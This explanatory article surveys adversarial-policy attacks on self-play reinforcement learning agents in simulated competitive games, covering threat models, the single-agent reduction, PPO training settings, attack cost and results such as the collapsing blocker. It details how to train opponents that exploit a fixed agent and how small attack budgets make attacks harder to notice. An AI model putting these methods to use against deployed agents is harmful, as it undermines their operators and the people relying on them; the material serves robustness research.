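# Adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents in simulated competitive games

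## The games, the victims and the basic terms

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained solely to make one particular opponent lose. The standard example comes from You Shall Not Pass, a simulated game in which one humanoid robot, the runner, has to cross a finish line and another, the blocker, has to stop it. Against an ordinary blocker, the runner gets across in about half of its games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) matched the runner with a blocker that drops to the ground, never gets up, twists its limbs into odd positions and makes no attempt to get in the way. The runner usually falls over anyway and loses 86 per cent of these games.

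The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first to report this kind of attack. It released the paper in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The runner is the victim, the blocker on the ground is the adversary, and the people who trained the blocker are the attackers. The attackers did not train the victim, which OpenAI had built in 2017 for another purpose. Gleave told Filan (2020) in an interview that his group preferred to use somebody else's agents so that nobody could blame the result on the group having trained the victim badly. How much the example proves therefore depends a good deal on what OpenAI had done to make the runner robust.

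### Policies, rewards and PPO

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Here the rule is a neural network, the observation is a list of numbers describing bodies and positions, and the action is a set of forces for the robot's joints. The simulator advances in small timesteps, and at each one both agents observe and act. An episode is one complete game, from the starting positions to a win, a loss or the time limit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward, a number the designers assign to what happens in the game. In these games most of the reward comes at the end, as a large bonus for winning or a large penalty for losing.

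Because the reward comes so late, it is hard to tell which of a winning runner's many moves deserve credit. The usual remedy is to learn a value function alongside the policy. The value function estimates how much reward the agent will go on to collect from a given state. The advantage of an action is how well things went after it minus how well the value function predicted they would go. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

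The difficulty is how far to move at once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes several passes over it before collecting more. Reusing data like this can drag the policy a long way from the one that produced the data, and so PPO maximizes a deliberately cautious objective:

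$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, Â is the estimated advantage of the action at timestep t, and Ê is the average over the batch. The ratio r is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one (it is not a reward). With ε at 0.2, the setting in both the OpenAI and the Berkeley experiments, an update gets credit for making a good action up to 20 per cent more likely or a bad action up to 20 per cent less likely, but no credit for any change beyond that. The minimum deliberately limits the credit but not the penalty, so if an update has made a bad action 50 per cent more likely, the full penalty counts.

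Schulman and colleagues tested clipping by comparing versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. OpenAI trained the victims with PPO, and the Berkeley group also used PPO to train its adversaries, so the attack does not depend on a better learning algorithm.

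### The four games

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues designed the games for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) to show that simple contests can produce complicated physical skills. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Gleave and colleagues used all of them except Run to Goal, a race with the same setup as You Shall Not Pass. They counted Sumo as two games, one for each type of body. They scored the games as follows.

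| Game | Bodies | Who wins | Released agents | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Two humanoids | The kicker, if the ball goes between the posts; otherwise the goalie, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal | Three kickers, three goalies | Recurrent |
| You Shall Not Pass | Two humanoids | The runner, if it reaches the finish line; otherwise the blocker | One runner, one blocker | Feed-forward |
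| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids | The player still standing after the other has fallen | Three | Recurrent |
| Sumo Ants | Two four-legged "ants" | As in Sumo Humans | Four | Recurrent |

The humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom and 17 joints it can drive, while the ant has 12 degrees of freedom and 8 such joints. The ant is much harder to knock over. Gleave pointed out to Filan that an ant can stay up by applying a constant force at its joints, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. Both Sumo games take place in a round arena, and Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout in which the players and the ball start from random positions.

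An agent observes its own joint angles, its joint velocities and the contact forces on its body. A humanoid also observes its velocity, the forces in its actuators and a description of how its mass is distributed. Each agent observes its opponent's relative position and joint angles, but not the opponent's velocities. The opponent's pose takes up 24 entries of the observation for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. A kicker or goalie also observes the position of the ball relative to itself and to the goal. A sumo wrestler observes its torso's orientation, each player's distance from the edge of the ring and the time remaining. Bansal and colleagues withheld the full state of the simulation to stay closer to what a real robot might have. The entries for the opponent's pose matter here because the opponent can change them just by moving its limbs.

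OpenAI's training rewards differed slightly from the rules in the table, and one difference is relevant to the blocker that never stands up. During training, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was on its feet at the end and 0 if it was not. A successful goalie earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing upright, bonuses the designers added to make the defending look more realistic. The victims therefore practised against blockers and goalies that were rewarded for staying upright, unlike the later adversaries. Stopping the runner while lying down was still better than letting the runner through, which lost the blocker 1,000 points. Because of the bonuses, one player's gain did not always equal the other's loss, so the training games were not strictly zero-sum, although the attack literature treats them that way. OpenAI's rules and those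 in the attack literature also differ on when a fall in Sumo counts as a tie.

### How OpenAI trained the victims

OpenAI released the trained networks together with the games. The kickers, the runner and all the sumo players make eleven victims, and those within a game differ in the random seed used to train them. There is only one runner, so the best-known demonstration of the attack used a single network as the victim. The runner's network is feed-forward, so it reacts only to the current observation. The others are LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from one timestep to the next. Bansal and colleagues switched to LSTMs after feed-forward policies performed poorly in Sumo and in Kick and Defend.

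The victims all learned by self-play, playing against current or earlier copies of themselves or of their training partner. In Sumo, the two players can share one policy, but a runner has to train against a separate blocker that improves at the same time. Gleave and colleagues report that the victims trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps.

A beginner could not have learned from a reward for winning or losing alone, because a humanoid that moves at random never gets near a goal. OpenAI therefore started with a dense reward, given at every timestep for things like standing and moving forward, and phased it out over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. When agents kept the dense reward throughout training, goalies learned to stand well but not to defend, and kickers learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

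The choice of practice opponent also mattered. When each agent always played the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues had better results with opponents drawn at random from older versions. To measure the difference in Sumo, they trained four agents with different sampling rules and played them against each other. The humanoid trained only against the newest opponent won 25 per cent of these games on average, while the one trained against opponents from the more recent half of the history won 63 per cent. For ants, drawing from the whole history worked best, with a win rate of 50 per cent compared with 34 per cent for the newest-only rule.

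Even so, long training produced agents that had overfitted to one opponent's behavior and did badly against an opponent trained from a different random seed. *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's blog post about the project, describes the team's remedy, a pool of policies that train in parallel and take turns as opponents. In Sumo, a pool of three produced clearly better humanoids but made little difference for ants. It is less clear how far the released victims were trained this way. Gleave and colleagues say they were trained in pairs against random old versions of the opponent, and don't mention a pool.

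### Why people expected self-play agents to be robust

A self-play agent spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to beat it. The opponent improves as the agent does, which OpenAI argued keeps the difficulty at the right level throughout. The agents appeared to learn real skills. Runners learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, and kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting.

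Some of this carried over to situations outside the game. Bansal and colleagues took a humanoid trained in Sumo, filled the opponent's part of its observation with zeros and hit it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never met in training. At the weakest setting, it stayed up for an average of 372 of a possible 500 timesteps, against 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. At the strongest setting, the averages were 123 and 95. Unlike the wind, an adversary is trained to find the push that the wrestler handles worst.

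There is also a theoretical reason, based on Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies such that neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent, however strangely it plays, can do better against an equilibrium policy than an equilibrium opponent would. An equilibrium runner might still lose many games if the rules favour blockers, but a blocker could not use a trick to raise its win rate above the equilibrium level. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) starts from the points that a victim at equilibrium would not be exploitable and that self-play is a popular way of approximating an equilibrium.

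The quality of the approximation depends on whether each player responds to its opponent's average behaviour or only to its latest policy. In fictitious play, the classical method, each player repeatedly works out the best response to its opponent's average behaviour so far. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) restates the known result that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker if each player responds only to its opponent's latest policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) includes a short proof that such a sequence has reached an equilibrium if it ever settles down, but adds that it may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best answer to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock, so the players cycle forever. The equilibrium is to choose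 each at random a third of the time.

Playing against old versions, as OpenAI's agents did, borrows from fictitious play and should damp this cycling. The full guarantee doesn't carry over, because the theorem concerns averages of (nearly) best responses, while an agent in ordinary self-play takes a small step towards a better response before its opponent changes too. Gleave told Filan he thought such training could settle at a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from small changes but a very different opponent might still win. Two partners may also share a weakness, which neither has any reason to fix if the other never exploits it.

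Researchers knew about these gaps before 2019. I think the field's confidence was based more on the track record, which was and still is impressive.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lists superhuman play in chess and Go and expert human-level play in Stratego and StarCraft as successes. Agents that beat the best humans did not seem likely to lose to an opponent lying crumpled on the floor. The paper also cautions that most of these successes came in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving is probably not one.

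Self-play still appeals there. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains simulated drivers without human demonstrations, argues much as OpenAI did in 2017 that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies meant for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions in scenarios the team constructed, but they also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, plausibly because they had trained mostly with copies of themselves.

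## What the attacker controls, sees and knows

Testing an agent's robustness starts with choosing a threat model, a description of what the attacker controls, sees during play and knows about the victim. A victim that resists one kind of attacker may lose badly to another, so a reported win rate means little without a clear threat model.

### Altering the inputs and acting in the world

Early attacks on reinforcement learning agents mostly altered the victim's inputs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents to play four Atari games and then changed the screen images before they reached the policy network. They used the fast gradient sign method, which came from research on image classifiers:

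$$\eta=\delta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here η is the change to the image x, θ is the network's weights and y is the policy's probabilities for the available actions. J is a loss that rises as the policy's most likely action becomes less likely. The attacker uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by δ in that direction.

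In many cases a δ of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the picture in that format removes the change. An attacker couldn't show it to the agent on a normal screen and would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network. Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it adds a fake ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real one.

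Gleave and colleagues let the attacker control only the opponent. In Pong, for example, the attacker could choose where to put its paddle but couldn't add a second ball to what the victim sees. The victim observes the opponent's actions accurately, so its inputs are natural observations, even when the attacker has arranged for them to be misleading. Gleave and colleagues compare this to financial trading, where anyone can send orders that appear in a rival's market data, but nobody can change a third party's orders.

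The practical argument for this threat model is that an attacker can train an opponent just by playing the game, while tampering with what the victim sees is hard. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), consider an agent that plays an online video game. To change what the agent sees, an attacker would have to find and exploit a flaw in the game server. They guess that this would take professional hackers tens of thousands of hours, with no guarantee of success.

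The limits on the attacker also differ. Huang and colleagues cap the size of the change to the victim's inputs. A humanoid adversary has no such cap and can alter the entries for its pose as much as its joints allow, but only by moving a simulated body that obeys the physics. Unlike an attacker who only changes inputs, it can also touch the victim. A win could therefore come from an ordinary shove, and showing that the victim lost because of what it observed takes a separate experiment.

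The term "black-box" can obscure the difference between what an attacker knows and what they control. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who couldn't see the victim's network. These attackers trained their own policy on the same game, worked out the input changes that would fool it and applied them to the victim's inputs. The attack was less effective, especially if the attackers also didn't know the victim's training algorithm, but it still harmed the victim's performance considerably in most games. The black-box attackers in the Berkeley experiments have no control over the victim's inputs, but they can play the actual victim as often as they like.

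### How a fixed victim turns the game into a single-agent problem

Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player Markov game:

$$M=\left(S,(A_\alpha,A_\nu),T,(R_\alpha,R_\nu)\right)$$

The subscript α stands for the adversary and ν for the victim. S is the set of states, each A is a player's set of possible actions, and each R is a player's reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν) gives the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the players choose actions a_α and a_ν. Each player tries to maximize its total discounted reward, in which a reward t timesteps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The group studied zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable.

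While both players are learning, neither faces a stable problem, because the result of an action depends on an opponent that keeps changing. Fixing the victim's policy, π_ν, removes this difficulty. The players move at the same time, so the victim's choice depends on the state but not on the adversary's current action. The probability that the victim picks a_ν and the game then moves to s′ is therefore

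$$P(s',a_\nu\mid s,a_\alpha)=\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

Summing over everything the victim might do gives a transition function that depends only on the adversary's action:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

The same averaging gives the adversary's expected reward:

$$r_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)\,R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s')$$

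For continuous actions such as joint forces, the sums become integrals. Because the victim is now part of the environment, the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) state this result as a proposition in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. Their proof is a little loose because they write the victim's action probability as a constant. Training the adversary never changes that probability, but it still varies across states and actions, so it has to stay inside the sums above.

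The attacker never has to calculate these sums. Even an attacker with the simulator's source code doesn't know T_α, because it includes the victim's policy. But every game against the victim produces samples from T_α, and reinforcement learning needs only samples. The cycling that can occur in rock-paper-scissors self-play can't occur here, because only the attacker's policy changes.

Recurrent victims complicate the picture. The formulas assume that the victim's action depends only on the current state, which is true of the runner in You Shall Not Pass. The actions of the other ten, the LSTMs, also depend on a memory h, which changes with each new observation o_ν:

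$$a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid o_\nu,h),\qquad h'=f(h,o_\nu)$$

The reduction still works if the state includes the victim's memory, so that each state is a pair (s, h), but the adversary can't see h. The victim may react differently in two moments that look the same to the adversary, depending on what the victim saw earlier. An adversary with its own memory could try to infer h. Guo and colleagues, who say they followed the Berkeley group's choice of network, used feed-forward adversaries. These have no memory, so they have to find moves that work across the different values h might take.

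### A small example

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. Say the adversary gains a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, and the victim shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The game has only one state, so all that remains is to average the reward over the victim's choices:

$$r_\alpha(\text{heads})=0.6(+1)+0.4(-1)=+0.2$$

$$r_\alpha(\text{tails})=0.6(-1)+0.4(+1)=-0.2$$

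The adversary should show heads every time. It then wins 60 per cent of the rounds and earns 0.2 points a round on average. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and the expected payoff is 0, so the victim's exploitability is 0.2.

Always showing heads is a bad strategy in general, because an opponent who noticed could show tails and win every round. Like lying on the ground in You Shall Not Pass, it works only because of a habit of this particular victim. Against a victim that shows heads and tails equally often at random, it would score 0 on average, as would every other strategy.

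The example also shows how unlimited play helps the attacker. After 100 rounds, the attacker's estimate of how often the victim shows heads has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60 per cent is hard to tell from 50. After 10,000 rounds, the standard error is about half a point and the habit is obvious. A humanoid's habits are much harder to find because they may appear in only a few of an enormous number of states.

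### What published attacks assume about access

Later work gave the attacker more information. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what the victim observes and does. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's reward at each timestep. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) go furthest in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, letting the adversary look inside the victim's network before each move.

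| Attack | What the attacker has besides play | What remains hidden or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues (2019) | Nothing | The victim's weights and activations |
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | The victim's observations and actions | Its policy network and its model of how states change |
| Guo and colleagues (2021) | The victim's reward at each timestep | Its observations, value function and policy network |
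| Casper and colleagues (2022) | The victim's action probabilities, value estimate and activations, in the same timestep | The amount of practice, which may be limited |

Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others. Wu and colleagues argue that both players observe the same environment and that anyone can see what the victim does from its effects. This is reasonable for Pong and other video games with a shared screen, but less convincing for the OpenAI robots, which sense things about their own bodies that an opponent can't.

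Guo and colleagues point out that a player's reward follows from the result of the game and from statistics such as enemies killed or resources collected, which they say every player can see. The result is certainly public, but the running statistics may not be, since a StarCraft player can't normally see the other side's stockpile. As a fallback, they suggest training the adversary where the rewards are visible and then using it elsewhere, which works only to the extent that the attack transfers.

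The victim's developers are the people most likely to have access to its network. Casper and colleagues present this as an advantage for the defender, because developers can search for flaws with tools that outsiders lack. An outsider would need the weights, which the developer might have released. Casper and colleagues are also stricter than the other papers about how much the attacker can practice against the victim. They note that games may be expensive, or that a developer who offers the agent through an online interface may cap their number, whereas Gleave and colleagues allow unlimited games.

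How much the adversary gains from access to the victim's activations and action probabilities depends on what it can already see. If the victim has no memory and both players see the full state, these are functions of that state. The adversary could learn them from enough experience, so access only saves it that training. If the victim is recurrent or has private sensors, access reveals information that no ordinary opponent would have, so a loss is weaker evidence about how the victim would fare in normal play. An adversary that saw the victim's actual move in advance, rather than just its probabilities, could win every round of matching pennies, even against a victim playing the equilibrium strategy.

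### Partial control and less conspicuous attacks

All four of these attacks give the attacker full control of the opponent. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, which appeared at ICLR in 2024, consider an attacker who has hijacked an existing agent but meets resistance. At each timestep, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability b and its original policy with probability 1 − b. The policy that the victim actually faces is the mixture

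$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)=(1-b)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)+b\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)$$

where the hat marks the original policy and the tilde the attacker's. The attacker chooses the latter to make the victim's expected reward as low as possible. The number b is the attack budget. At 1 the attacker has full control, as in the Berkeley experiments, and at 0 there is no attack. The problem still reduces to a single-agent one, because the original policy is as fixed as the victim and the attacker can average over both.

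In matching pennies, suppose the hijacked player originally showed heads half the time. With a budget of b, it shows heads with probability 0.5 + 0.5b and earns 0.2b points a round against a victim that shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The gain is therefore proportional to the attacker's degree of control. In longer games it may not be, since a single intervention at the right moment can decide the result.

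An attacker may also limit the budget to look less suspicious. A blocker that never gets up is easy to spot, even in a still image. Casper and colleagues call any policy adversarial if it makes the target fail, even if it is this obvious, but Liu and colleagues want attacks that are harder to notice. They prove that a small budget limits both the damage to the victim and the change in which states are visited. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attack with budget b and discount factor γ can change the victim's expected total reward by at most 2b/(1 − γ)² and shift the distribution of visited states by at most 2γb/(1 − γ).

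These bounds are very loose for long games, as the paper partly acknowledges. With γ at 0.99, as in the Berkeley experiments, the victim's total reward can't exceed 100, but the bound on the damage is 20,000b, which passes 100 once the attacker controls more than 0.5 per cent of the timesteps. The bound on the shift in states stops being informative at a budget of about 1 per cent.

The support for realistic budgets therefore comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues used RoboSumo, a wrestling game for simulated robots with several legs, and counted ties as half a win. Against victims without a defence, attackers with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 scored 0.59, 0.78 and 0.90. The smaller budgets shifted the distribution of states less, and their videos show movements closer to normal play. Liu and colleagues also compared an attacker with a budget of 0.2 with an unrestricted one that had the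 same win rate, and the restricted attacker caused a much smaller shift. Since full control usually wins more, the unrestricted attacker in this comparison was presumably not the strongest available. Smaller budgets thus make attacks stealthier by this measure but less successful, and the measure doesn't establish whether a person watching, or a trained detector, would notice the attack.

### Whether the victim stays fixed

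The attacks in the table all train against a victim whose policy doesn't change. Gleave and colleagues defend this by pointing to safety-critical systems, whose developers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults. Wu and colleagues add that the operator of an online game couldn't retrain its agent after every match. Training takes a great deal of play (hundreds of millions of episodes for OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents), and the operator must also check that the new version still beats ordinary players.

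A fixed victim can still be unpredictable. It may choose its actions at random, and a recurrent victim may react to what its opponent did earlier in the game. The reduction covers both cases as long as the victim's policy stays the same.

If the victim keeps learning between games, T_α and r_α change too. In matching pennies, a victim that notices the adversary always plays heads can switch to tails, and the adversary goes from gaining 0.2 points a round to losing a full point. One could still treat the problem as single-agent by counting the victim's weights as part of the hidden state, but they wouldn't reset when a new game began. The attacker couldn't practise millions of times against the same target, and every practice game might teach the victim something.

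A victim that keeps learning can still be exploited. Liu and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors between an attacker and a victim that adapt at the same pace. They tried small gradient steps and full best responses, with the players updating together or in turn. None of the four combinations brought the victim's exploitability close to zero, because each player kept adapting to the other's latest strategy.

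Most deployed agents would probably fall somewhere in between, with a policy that stays fixed for weeks or months until the developer releases an update. The attacker then has to find a weakness and use it before the next release. That may be plenty of time with a copy of the agent and a fast simulator, but the attacker can play far fewer practice games if each one has to run at normal speed on the developer's servers.

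## Training an adversary with standard reinforcement learning

An attacker with a copy of the victim and a fast simulator can train an adversary with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues used off-the-shelf PPO from Stable Baselines, a public software library. Each adversary started from random weights, trained for 20 million timesteps and received a reward only at the end of each game. They repeated the training with five random seeds for every victim and kept the best result.

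### Putting the victim inside the environment

Standard reinforcement learning software handles one agent at a time. It sends the environment an action and gets back an observation and a reward. These games need two actions at every timestep, so the attacker writes a wrapper that runs the victim's network to get the victim's action, passes both actions to the game, and returns only the adversary's observation and reward. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Safe RL Team's independent reimplementation of the attack, does this in a few lines of code.

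The wrapper has to give the victim its own observation, not the adversary's. If the victim is recurrent, the wrapper also has to carry its memory from one timestep to the next and clear it before a new game. Both are easy to get wrong, and either mistake makes the victim play badly for reasons unrelated to the attack, which makes the adversary's win rate meaningless. It is sensible to test the wrapped victim against a normal opponent before any training. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the normal blocker should win about 47 per cent of the games.

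### A reward only at the end

The adversary receives a positive reward if it wins and a negative reward if it loses or ties. Safe RL Team used 1,000 and −1,000. The adversary gets no reward for standing, moving forward or touching the ball, and never receives the dense reward that OpenAI's agents had at the start of their training.

Gleave describes this as the same sparse reward that the self-play opponents received. The timing is the same, but OpenAI's blocker had to be standing at the end to get its full reward, and the adversary doesn't. Some of the difference in style between the two blockers may therefore come from the reward rather than from training against a fixed victim.

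Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in Sumo. In OpenAI's version, the game is a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. In their version, the player left standing wins, so an adversary can win by confusing the victim from a distance. Under the old rule, training with PPO would have discouraged the behavior they were looking for, because the adversary's penalty for a tie is the same as for a loss.

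To carry the final result back to earlier moves, PPO relies on the value function V. At each timestep, it measures how far V's prediction for the current state s was off:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

In this formula, r is the reward received at that timestep (not the probability ratio in PPO's objective) and γ is the discount factor. The advantage of an action is a weighted sum of the errors that follow it:

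$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The reward is 0 until the last timestep, so δ is essentially the change in the predicted outcome. Suppose the adversary twists an arm and the runner begins to stumble. If the value function has learned that stumbling runners tend to lose, the predicted outcome for the adversary rises, and PPO makes the twist more likely.

The group set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95. With these settings, a change in the prediction ten timesteps after an action counts for 54 per cent of its full weight, and a change fifty timesteps after counts for less than 5 per cent. Most early moves are therefore too far from the final result to get much credit from it directly. Their credit depends on the value function, which has to learn over many games which situations lead to a win.

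Gleave didn't expect this to work, because he thought a beginner had no chance against a capable victim without easier stages to learn from. OpenAI had phased in its sparse reward for much the same reason. Gleave told Filan that his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying. But the adversary has an easier task than OpenAI's beginners did. A goalie wins if the kicker fails to score, and a blocker wins if the runner fails to arrive, so either can win before it has learned to stand up.

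The attacks on Kick and Defend all have the goalie as the adversary because a kicker can't win just by making its opponent fail. It would then have to get up and score, and Gleave points out that reinforcement learning is generally bad at this kind of two-step task. In early experiments, the goalie worked a little better as the adversary. The group later improved its technique a good deal but, at the time of the interview, had not tried the kicker again. The lack of a successful attack on the goalies is therefore only weak evidence that they are robust.

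### Starting from scratch

The group tried starting attackers from normal opponents instead of random weights, but Gleave told Filan that further training brought no improvement. An attacker that started as the normal blocker would have had plenty of wins to learn from, since that blocker wins nearly half of its games.

He takes this as evidence that self-play had settled at a local equilibrium, which PPO's small changes don't lead out of. A normal blocker would probably have to play worse for a long time before it learned to win from the ground, whereas a network with random weights has no good technique to lose. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work even on victims at a local equilibrium, because a random starting point probably lies outside the region from which training would lead back to that equilibrium.

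The experiment also suggests that the standing bonus wasn't the only thing keeping the normal blocker upright, since removing it apparently didn't let the blocker discover the new tactics easily.

An adversary trained from scratch starts as a randomly initialized network, and most of what it tries will not beat a competent victim. Gleave suspects that training this way never finds some adversarial policies.

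### The settings and what they do

The adversaries and victims trained with the same algorithm but at very different scales. The values for the victims come from Bansal and colleagues.

| Setting | Adversary | Victim | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16,384 timesteps | 409,600 timesteps | How much play PPO collects before changing the policy |
| Mini-batch size | 4,096 timesteps | 5,120 timesteps | How much of the batch goes into each change of the weights |
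| Passes over each batch | 4 | 3 (recurrent) or 6 (feed-forward) | How often PPO reuses the same play |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | The size of each change to the weights |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.99 | 0.995 | How much a later reward counts |
| Advantage setting, λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | How far ahead the advantage looks past the value function's next prediction |
| Clipping range, ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | When PPO stops giving credit for a larger change |

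The adversary plays eight copies of the game at once, and each batch contains 2,048 timesteps from each copy. PPO splits the batch into four mini-batches and goes through them four times, updating the weights sixteen times before it discards the data and collects a new batch. Over 20 million timesteps, it repeats this cycle about 1,220 times.

A larger batch averages out more of the luck in individual games and is more likely to contain a rare win, but it allows fewer rounds of updates for the same amount of play. The learning rate involves a similar tradeoff, since a low one wastes data and a high one can ruin a policy that was starting to work. PPO's clipping reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

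With the adversary's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 timesteps away for less than 1 per cent. The victims' discount factor of 0.995 gives 61 and 8 per cent. The lower setting should favour attacks that defeat the victim quickly over those that need long preparation. Discounting also reduces the penalty for a later loss, so an adversary that can't yet win still does better by lasting longer.

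Gleave and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate, number of mini-batches and number of passes over the data through random search and some manual tuning. They tried 100 random combinations on two games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. They sampled batch sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, both on a logarithmic scale. The search also covered the entropy coefficient, which sets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its final value was zero, so the adversary explores only through the randomness already in its policy.

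The researchers chose the other two main settings, the number of copies of the game and the length of training, by inspection. Returns diminished beyond eight copies and beyond 20 million timesteps, although the researchers considered up to 40 million. The discount factor and the remaining settings are the library's defaults.

The clearest success came in You Shall Not Pass, which was not one of the two games in the search, so that result doesn't depend on settings tuned to the game. Sumo Ants wasn't in the search either, so unsuitable settings might explain some of its poor results, but these experiments can't show how much.

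### What the attack costs

The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. The adversary's share of that is

$$\frac{20}{1360}\approx 1.5\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{20}{680}\approx 2.9\%$$

Gleave and colleagues report that training an adversary against one victim for 20 million timesteps takes about 8 hours on four cores of a server processor, or roughly 700 timesteps a second. Gleave told Filan that anyone could run the experiments on a desktop PC in under 24 hours. An attacker limited to one live match at a time, at ten decisions a second, would need 23 days of uninterrupted play to reach the same number of timesteps.

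The paper's prominently quoted figure of less than 3 per cent of the victim's training covers a single training run. Five seeds take 100 million timesteps, or 7 to 15 per cent of the victim's training. The search for good settings adds to this. The paper doesn't give the length of the search runs, but 100 full-length runs would take 2 billion timesteps, more than any of the victims had. Shorter runs would reduce that total, and an attacker who copies the published settings doesn't need to search.

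Comparing timesteps also exaggerates how much less training the adversary had than its victims. If OpenAI used its published batch size throughout, the victims went through about 1,700 to 3,300 rounds of collecting play and updating the policy, compared with the adversary's 1,220. The adversary used far less play mainly because its batches were 25 times smaller. Even so, the attack takes little compute compared with training the victim, and the victim's developers could easily run it themselves before release.

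### Results in the four games

Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 matches between each victim and the best adversary trained against it. For some comparisons, they give figures for the median victim in each game, with victims ranked by how far the adversary outdoes the best normal opponent.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker, so the runner's success rate falls from about 53 per cent to 14 per cent. The adversary wins from the ground, without touching the runner. Weights & Biases reran the group's code and recorded videos, and its report *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes a blocker that curls into a ball.

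In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie wins 93 per cent of its games against the median kicker, compared with 80 per cent for the normal goalie. This gain is smaller than the one against the runner, but a goalie that already wins 80 per cent has little room to improve. The attack cuts the kicker's chances of winning from at most 20 per cent to at most 7, which is proportionally nearly as large a drop as the runner's.

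The adversarial goalie falls over, writhes and makes no attempt to block the ball. In the Weights & Biases videos, the kicker hesitates and then runs out of time, falls on the way to the ball or misses it. In Safe RL Team's version, the kicker tends to stay on its feet but never kicks. A normal goalie paces from side to side to mirror the kicker, and Weights & Biases suggest that the kicker fails because this movement is missing. That is a guess based on a few videos, and it wouldn't explain why a goalie moving at random is much less effective against the kicker.

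This tactic fails in Sumo Humans, because a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary instead learns to kneel stably in the centre of the ring, and doesn't try to knock the victim down. Weights & Biases describe it leaning back with its arms flailing out or behind it. Victim 1 falls over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. The adversary beats victims 2 and 3 in only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than the best normal opponent does. The median victim loses 63 per cent of its games to the adversary and 71 per cent to the best normal wrestler.

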